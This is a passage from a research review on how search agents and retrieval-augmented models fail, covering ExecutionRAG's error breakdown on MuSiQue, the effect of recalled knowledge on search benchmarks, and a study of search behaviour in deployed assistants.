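They also investigated why models failed despite having sufficient knowledge, by giving each model only the pages it had opened that were on the route. If the model still failed, they called this forgetting. If it now succeeded, they attributed the original failure to clutter from the search. Forgetting was more common by about 10 points on average, and they concluded that it is the main problem. But about 4 of those points come from gpt-oss-120b alone, whose failures were all classed as forgetting. Clutter was the more common cause for GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and o3-Pro.

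### ExecutionRAG: when the model stops too soon

A model's searches can also move away from the original question. When asked who married the publisher of *The North Star*, one system found William Cooper Nell, who wrote for the newspaper but didn't publish it, and then searched for Nell's wife. A passage about the marriage of Frederick Douglass, the actual publisher, was available the whole time. Wei and colleagues call this search drift, and built a system, ExecutionRAG, to find out how much of it they could prevent.

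ExecutionRAG keeps a list of unanswered sub-questions. It uses the list to choose each search, records the passages that seem to answer each sub-question, and gives its final answer when no sub-questions remain or the search budget runs out. The comparison system, A-RAG, has the same model (GPT-4o-mini), search tools and documents but no list. So if only ExecutionRAG finds a needed passage, A-RAG could have found it too but never made the right search. The table sorts each system's wrong answers to 1,000 MuSiQue questions.

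| Reason for the wrong answer | A-RAG | ExecutionRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrieved a needed passage | 382 | 234 |
| Reasoned badly or answered too soon | 52 | 138 |
| Gave up | 36 | 70 |
| The two scoring methods disagreed | 81 | 91 |
| Total | 551 | 533 |

The list cut the number of errors with missing evidence by 148, but total errors fell by only 18, mostly because premature answers and abstentions increased. Results were similar with a different retriever, where errors with missing evidence fell from 383 to 274 and total errors fell from 577 to 572.

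Part of the drop of 148 in missing-evidence errors may come from relabelling. If ExecutionRAG marked an item as settled too early, the error went into the second row even if a passage was missing. A-RAG keeps no list, so its premature answers usually stayed in the first row. If ExecutionRAG made as many ordinary reasoning errors as A-RAG (52), the other 86 errors in its second row would be relabelled cases, and missing-evidence errors would have fallen by only 62, from 382 to 320. Sorting both systems' errors by the same rule would show how much of the drop came from relabelling.

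ExecutionRAG helped most on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where accuracy as scored by a judge model rose from 59.8% to 74.3% with about the same amount of retrieved text. The gain was smaller, from 66.7% to 73.0%, when accuracy was measured by whether the response contained the reference answer.

The premature answers are not clear evidence of recall, because a model could also answer too early after misreading a passage. The analysis also covers only wrong answers. Correct answers given when a needed passage is missing would be better evidence of memory, and the existing logs should be enough to count them.

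### Memory that looks like good searching

Developers often train models to search by rewarding correct final answers, whether the model looked them up or remembered them. Memory can also inflate test scores. In *Think Big, Search Small* (2026), DeepSeek gave exactly the right answer to 36.65% of 3,869 questions used to test search agents, without searching. The researchers therefore had Qwen3-32B write the final answers in their experiments, so that scores would reflect the search. This reduces memory's effect but doesn't remove it, because Qwen3-32B still got 18.58% right from memory.

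Training a model to search doesn't guarantee that it will use the results well, either. Tongyi-DeepResearch, which Alibaba built for long searches, had sufficient knowledge for 53.5% of WebDetective questions but answered only 18.5% correctly, and it never declined to answer when it should have. Its fairly small size, 30 billion parameters, may explain some of this.

Memory can also interfere with a search already under way. In *The Library Theorem* (2026), an agent had to follow an index to a page and report what it found there. It followed the steps when the content was unfamiliar. With familiar encyclopedia content, it often answered from memory or kept generating text instead of opening the page, and its accuracy fell sharply in some tests. Recall was more helpful in SynthWorlds, where it helped models find the right links, and GPT-5 used it to name bridge entities that no search had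 found.

Few studies have observed deployed systems directly. The best evidence comes from Amani and colleagues, who collected 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The assistants searched in about 3% to 6% of their responses, depending on the product. They didn't necessarily recall facts in all the others, since many requests need no outside information and some conversations may predate the current search tools.

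When the assistants did search, most of the words in their queries came from the conversation or from earlier results. A small share apparently came from memory, and that share grew as the search went on. We would expect this if models sometimes supply a missing link from memory, though Amani and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the sources perfectly.

They also checked each of the assistant's claims against the pages it had retrieved or cited. At least 15% to 20% of the claims had no support in any of these pages, so they probably came from memory. In ChatGPT's responses, these unsupported claims scored 2.84 out of 5 for factuality, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the citation beside them. Some of the supported claims may also have come from memory. The users' prompts were everyday requests rather than multi-hop questions, so we can't tell from these records how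 often a deployed assistant takes one hop from a page and the next from memory.
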